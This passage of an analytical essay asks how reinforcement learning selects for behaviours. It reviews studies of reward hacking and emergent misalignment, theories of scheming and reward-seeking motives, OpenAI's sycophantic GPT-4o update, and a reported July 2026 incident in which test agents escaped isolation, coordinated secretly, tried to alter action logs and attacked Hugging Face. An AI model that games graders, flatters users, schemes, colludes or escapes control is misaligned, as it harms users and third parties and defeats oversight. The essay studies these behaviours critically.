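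*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a control model with a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of exploiting graders. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the test's prompts more strongly activated a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the network, in the model trained on exploits. This could be an early warning of misconduct, but it doesn't show that further training would have produced any. The result is some evidence of a shared internal change, but not of the effects of reward, because the model learned by imitating examples.

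An inoculation prompt changes the situation s, and therefore the slopes in the formula. If the prompt permits an exploit, the model can use it while following instructions, so the update may strengthen obedience more than deceit. This explanation is plausible, but the method doesn't always work. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B once with each of six prompts, the highest rates on the two main tests occurred with inoculation prompts.

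The permission may also need to be present during training. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to give it beforehand by training models on about 56,000 documents that described exploiting graders as acceptable. The models expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debates. But after reinforcement learning, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every model trained with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. Part of the increase came from the documents alone, which had already raised misconduct on the monitor test before reinforcement learning.

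### Habits in settings without reward

Training can also increase a rewarded behaviour in situations where it was not rewarded. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in their original form. After 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to the mathematical versions had risen from 8% to 82%. The rate also rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, although training had not rewarded this, and barely rose for requests rewritten as scenes in a story.

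Training selected for the mathematical habit, and the change with code was a by-product. The difference between code and stories suggests that the habit spread to situations the model processed similarly, but the experiment doesn't establish what that similarity was.

A habit can also depend closely on the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code*, exploitation nearly vanished once the prompt no longer mentioned the loophole. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation prompting can leave misconduct that appears only when the prompt matches or resembles the training prompt. Given the same inoculation prompt after fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 21.8% of the time if it had trained on another model's responses, and about 11.7% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own responses removed the misconduct under prompts that merely resembled the original. A test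 without the training prompt can therefore miss a by-product of training.

### Rewarded behaviour and motives

Models trained with and without an inoculation prompt can learn the same exploit for the same reward and still behave differently elsewhere, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model will pursue after training. Khursheed and colleagues found a similar difference in the reasoning models write before they answer. Among harmful answers from models already trained on the written rules, 92% came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the original model after the same later training. The same rewarded behaviour came with quite different justifications, though the written reasoning may not cause the answers.

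In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The training updates strengthen whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. They strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot has such thoughts and they contribute to its actions. If binning rubbish always earns reward during training, a high score can't show whether the robot is trying to bin rubbish or to get reward. Turner points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but didn't produce people whose main aim is to do so.

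*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An obvious example is an algorithm that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward. Turner's essay covers methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without such planning. Language models raise a different problem. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the updates may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimizer.

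Alex Mallen, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, asks which motives would cause a model to be selected. He finds three kinds that could all produce the highest-scoring behaviour:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The model wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- **Scheming.** The model has a long-term goal and seeks reward so that it will keep its influence after training.
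- **A kludge.** The model has a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a reward model, that together earn as much reward.

These models might edit the same tests during training but act very differently once they had a chance to gain power. The behaviour a motive produces after training is a by-product, because it played no part in earning the reward. Mallen suggests distinguishing some of the motives by credibly offering a model high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, but a model that wants to be released should refuse if accepting would lead developers to correct it.

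Mallen's classification identifies motives that could score well, but it is much less informative about how likely each one is. He acknowledges that real models don't reach the highest possible score and that habits from earlier training still influence them. A model penalised for an exploit early on may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. The update formula may also strengthen two motives at different rates, even when they lead to identical actions and earn identical rewards, because they depend on different weights.

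Carlsmith's argument about scheming is that a model with a goal beyond the episode has a reason to earn reward now if doing so helps preserve that goal. The goal can therefore survive even if training doesn't reward the later outcome. Mallen cites Carlsmith's further point that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, while comparatively few motives count as fitness-seeking.

One reader of Mallen's post replied that counting possible goals proves nothing unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn. Mallen himself gives reasons to expect fewer schemers. Working out how reward serves a distant goal takes extra reasoning, which training might discourage. And if a schemer only ever seeks reward during training, its original goal may fade from lack of use. The experiments above can't settle this, because misconduct in a short test doesn't show how far into the future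 a model's goals extend.

### When a by-product starts to earn reward

A by-product stays outside the feedback loop only while nothing in training responds to it. Suppose the coding agent left scripts behind in 2% of its attempts at first, but in 30% after training, because it had learned to write more scripts. The developer then adds a second grader, a language model that reads the folder. This grader treats leftover scripts as a sign of careful work and adds 0.1 to the reward.

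For leaving scripts, R₁ − R₀ used to be zero and is now 0.1, so training now selects for the habit. The earlier training also affects how fast the habit grows. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.02 at 2% and 0.21 at 30%, so the average update to the weight controlling the habit is almost eleven times as large as it would have been if the second grader had been there from the start. If the grader instead subtracted 0.1 for leaving scripts, the updates would be just as large but would make the habit less common.

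Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, a reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures than to otherwise similar answers. This is good evidence that training for the Nerdy personality selected for mentioning the creatures, rather than for some other quality of the answers.

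But the habit of mentioning goblins also spread beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The remaining third came from responses without that personality, where the habit may have begun as a by-product of training. OpenAI explained that later training can spread or reinforce a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse a model's outputs as examples to imitate or as preference data.

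Whether this later training selects for the creatures depends on how developers choose the data. If they keep answers because the facts are correct, the model also learns to copy any goblins that happen to appear in them, which is selection of goblins without selection for them. If raters prefer the answers with goblins, training selects for the goblins themselves. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

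Safety tests can also make a by-product of training subject to selection, as when developers discard models that frame colleagues. Mallen warns that training against similar tests may teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test. Golechha and colleagues saw a hint of this in one Olmo 32B model. Prompts suggesting that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than prompts asking it to act well, though the samples were small.

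### What would count as evidence

If an effect occurs during training, the easiest way to check whether it is rewarded is to change only that effect and grade the attempt again. For example, the developer can delete the scripts from a copy of a finished folder, or replace "goblin" in an answer with an ordinary word, and compare the scores of the two versions. Equal scores across many pairs would suggest that the effect is not directly rewarded. The effect might still influence a later step or another attempt, so the check has to include every reward that training credits to the behaviour.

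A retraining comparison tests the whole training process, but finding no difference isn't enough to show that an effect is a by-product. If a habit varies by ten percentage points between seeds, a few runs can't rule out that reward contributed five points. The developer needs to decide in advance how large a contribution would matter, and run enough seeds to detect it.

These checks can't help with behaviour that never occurs in training, such as framing a colleague during a coding task. To test for a cause, the developer has to identify the rewarded exploit that might be producing the misconduct and do a comparison run in which that exploit earns no reward. The tasks in that run should still be solvable, so that the model learns something. If misconduct rises only when the exploit earns reward, it is a by-product of learning the exploit, but if it rises equally in both runs, the cause lies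 elsewhere in the training.

Either result applies only to the graders, data and selection steps in the experiment. A developer who later adds a rater, reuses the model's outputs or starts using a new test to choose between models would have to check again.

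## Observation of deployed systems

Developers seldom retrain a released model to learn which reward produced one of its behaviours. Outside experiments, we can usually observe only one sequence of events, in which a company changed its training or released a model and an effect followed. To judge whether training selected for that effect, we need to know what earned reward, how long a stretch of behaviour each reward covered, and whether the effect could have changed that reward. Companies sometimes publish part of this information, but researchers who study users can measure an effect carefully without having any of it.

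### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives more detail and sounds less sure of the cause.

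According to the second account, the update combined changes to user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift larger.

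OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how such changes can be harmful only in combination. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 2 points and raises its score on user feedback by 3. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and user feedback 0.1, flattery lowers the reward by 1.5 points. One change shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, and flattery still lowers the reward by 0.5. A second change of the same size shifts them to 0.5 and 0.5, and flattery now raises the reward by 0.5. Neither change alone would have reversed the sign of R₁ − R₀, but together they do. A retraining comparison would therefore have to remove the thumbs signal from the complete update, because adding it to the old training procedure could miss the problem.

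During reinforcement learning, OpenAI has the model write new responses and scores them with its reward signals. If no user sees those responses, a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has to predict approval from earlier ratings, much as a frozen reward model does. If so, training selected for a style that had pleased people in the past, and making a particular user more dependent on ChatGPT would not have increased the reward in that update.

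Before deciding whether to release the model, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used ChatGPT. These people were reacting to the new model itself, so if its flattery pleased them, the flattery helped the model get released through an outer loop. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it relied on the favourable numbers. OpenAI reversed the decision after two days of monitoring wider use.

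OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part". It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that memory does so broadly. The explanation is plausible and consistent with the experiments on simulated users, but neither account reports a run of the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery would have appeared anyway.

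In the first account, OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This could discourage flattery that people tire of. It would also make reward depend on later consequences, so lasting changes in users might begin to affect it. If people who had become dependent on ChatGPT also reported being more satisfied, training could select for that dependence.

### Feeds that earn credit for the next click

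Social media companies use a program called a ranker to decide which posts each user sees first. A field experiment can show whether the ranking changes what people think. Researchers randomly assign some users to the ranked feed and others to the same posts in chronological order, then survey both groups weeks later. If the first group has become more hostile to a political party than the second, the ranking caused the difference. But the ranker's training was the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether training favoured the hostility.

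Suppose the ranker learns only from whether the user clicks on the post it has just shown. Users click on posts that attack the party 12% of the time and on neutral posts 10% of the time. Reading the attacks makes users more hostile, and hostile users click on later attacks 15% of the time. The ranker learns to show attacks because of their initial 2-point advantage. When the advantage grows to 5 points, training credits the attacks shown at that point, not the earlier ones that made users hostile. An early post with the same 12% click rate that changed no one's opinions would have been reinforced just as much.

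In this example, the ranker caused the shift in attitudes, and the shift leads the ranker to show more attacks. The shift is still a by-product, because training would favour equally clickable posts that influenced no one. It is also a case of niche construction, because users who have become more hostile change what later training favours.

The company could start selecting for the shift by rewarding the ranker for visits over the following month. It could also leave the reward unchanged, run two rankers on separate groups of users for two months, and keep the one whose users visit more. Any hostility a ranker created would then benefit only that ranker. If both rankers served the same users on alternate days, they would share the more hostile users, and much of the advantage would disappear. In simulated recommenders, an outer loop also strengthened changes in users that ordinary training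 had not favoured. A field study would need the ranker's training objective and the company's rules for choosing between rankers, as well as the survey, to tell whether a real feed's influence was selected for.

### Chatbot words in human speech

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words that it overuses, such as "delve" and "intricate", suddenly became more common in academic writing. Much of the increase could come from text that chatbots wrote. Researchers have therefore turned to speech, where it is easier to tell whether people have picked up the words themselves.

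Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. To find words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, they had it edit human-written texts and counted which words became more frequent. They then compared each of these words with a mixture of words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, weighted to match the word's frequency trend before ChatGPT's release. In the talks, the frequency of "delve" rose well above that of its mixture. Many of the 20 words that ChatGPT overuses most grew by roughly 25% to 50% a year, while others showed no significant change.

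Some speakers may have read their talks from scripts that a chatbot helped write. The podcasts are better evidence on this point, but their result is weaker. The rise in "delve" was statistically significant for podcasts on science and technology, business and education, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, but not for those on religion or sport. With five topics tested, p-values so close to the usual 0.05 threshold are not very convincing.

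Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked only at unscripted conversation, comparing 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts from before and after 2022. Of the 34 words on their list, 20 appeared in the episodes. Overall, use of these words rose by about 23%, while use of 87 synonyms rose by about 3%, which was not significant. The change varied a lot between words. Use of "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common.

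Anderson and colleagues took the same number of episodes of each podcast from both periods, but the episodes differed in length. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the first period and 31% in the second, so some of the change could come from its host and guests. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the rise or the language was changing anyway. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues found that words typical of language models have become more frequent in both the abstracts and the talks at machine-learning conferences, though conference talks are often scripted too. Together, the studies suggest that AI has probably had some influence on speech, but the size of that influence is uncertain.

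Why a chatbot overuses "delve" is a separate question from why people have started to say it. Anderson and colleagues cite a suggestion that training on human feedback produced the overuse. As with ChatGPT's goblins, training may have selected for the word itself or for a polished style that happened to contain it. Either way, training did not reward answers for leading people to use the word later, such as in a podcast the following year.

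The spread of words like "delve" into speech is therefore the closest parallel in deployed systems to the soil that earthworms enrich. It builds up from a very large number of answers, none of which makes a noticeable difference alone, and every chatbot shares the result. If raters come to find "delve" natural, they will give higher ratings to any answer that contains it, including answers from a rival company's model that had no part in making the word popular.

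Yakura and colleagues describe how the change could return to the models. Future models will learn from text that contains more of the favoured words, partly because people have adopted them. A word that caught on with people would become more common in the next model than an equally overused word that nobody picked up. Over several generations of models, this process could favour words for being catchy. It would still not reward any model for spreading them, and the text that chatbots write themselves may well influence future models more than what people say in podcasts. None of these studies measures how much of the vocabulary returns to the models through people.

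A model that made certain words popular could gain reward from doing so if the benefit stayed with that model. Suppose people got used to one chatbot's style and began to rate its rivals lower for sounding different, and its developer then chose which model to build on by comparing ratings with those rivals. A model that had shaped its users' taste more strongly would be more likely to be chosen. For the training updates themselves to favour shaping taste, the developer would also have to credit the later ratings to the earlier answers that shaped that taste.

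### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

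METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Most already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they had read a description of the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more, but agrees that this mistake led many agents to continue for days without improving their scores.

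OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, which measure a model without changing its weights. Its account of the incident mentions no weight update computed from those runs, and the company has since locked away the research model's weights. So on the published evidence, training didn't select for the damage to Hugging Face. METR did not examine whether the research model could have influenced other models, for instance by producing training data for them.

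However, OpenAI says in its technical report that earlier training may have contributed to the July attack by reinforcing the disposition behind it. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had received reward for similar conduct. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it and got a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In one of the runs that shaped the research model, agents probed their surroundings beyond the limits of the task more often as training went on.

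During training, agents also left notes for one another in a shared service that kept them after each attempt ended. Later agents found these notes, so they trained in an environment that earlier agents had changed. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which removed the notes, but within days agents in the evaluation had set up a new exchange. The removed notes can't explain this exchange. Training may have left a habit of communicating in the weights, or the agents may have been capable enough to come up with the idea themselves.

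The condition of differential benefit separates several kinds of behaviour that the reports describe together.

| Behaviour | Whose score it could raise | Evidence of reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probing beyond the task | The agent that probes | OpenAI found rewarded cases and a rising rate |
| Reading other agents' messages | The reader | OpenAI says that training reinforced improvised communication, without separating reading from writing |
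| Leaving messages | Other agents, and the writer if it gets a useful reply or rereads its own notes | As for reading |
| Risking one's own task to gather information for the group | Other agents | None reported |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Nobody who already had an accepted answer | None reported for the July runs |

METR saw several agents take the kind of risk in the fourth row, and some crashed or ended their own runs as a result. If the reward depends only on an agent's own task, a training update should discourage this. OpenAI thinks that improvised communication began as a carry-over from training in which agents officially work together. A willingness to make sacrifices for other agents could also be a by-product of that rewarded teamwork. A researcher gave METR a similar explanation for why agents followed one another's requests, but METR did not investigate it.

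METR also observed that many agents looked for ways to alter the record of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read, but showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. This also fits the reward, because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so the agents may have learned that it doesn't affect their scores. METR also considers it possible that they got the idea from the published description of the test.

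The attack did affect one kind of selection, the developers' choice of which models to keep. OpenAI withdrew the research model from use because of the attack and is changing its training so that graders reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken.

### Tracing behaviour to a reward

OpenAI's figures show that agents probed more often as training continued and that some earned reward by doing so, as we would expect if training selected for probing. But the rate would also have risen if agents had only learned to persist for longer and so had more time to probe. In the evaluation, messages and attacks did become more likely as agents reasoned more and faced harder tasks. Without a second training run, a match between an effect and a reward only suggests that training selected for the effect.

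Changing a model's instructions after training can help prevent harm, but it doesn't identify the reward responsible for the behavior either. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and software. As with the changed prompt in *Countdown-Code*, this reduction doesn't show which reward produced the tendency.

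METR has called for deeper investigations, according to The Decoder, to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's remedies address the actual cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its own investigation of the July attack took six days at OpenAI's offices and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

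A developer could begin with stored attempts at each training task, comparing the average reward when agents probed with the average for attempts of similar length when they didn't. Much higher rewards for probing would be evidence that training selected for it, though the agents that probed might also have been better at the task. The developer could then retrain from an earlier version of the model, using graders that give no reward for what probing obtains, and repeat the evaluation in a secure environment. If the retrained agents probed much less, the old rewards would be responsible for the difference. If they still abandoned their own tasks to help one another, the developer could vary the teamwork training next.
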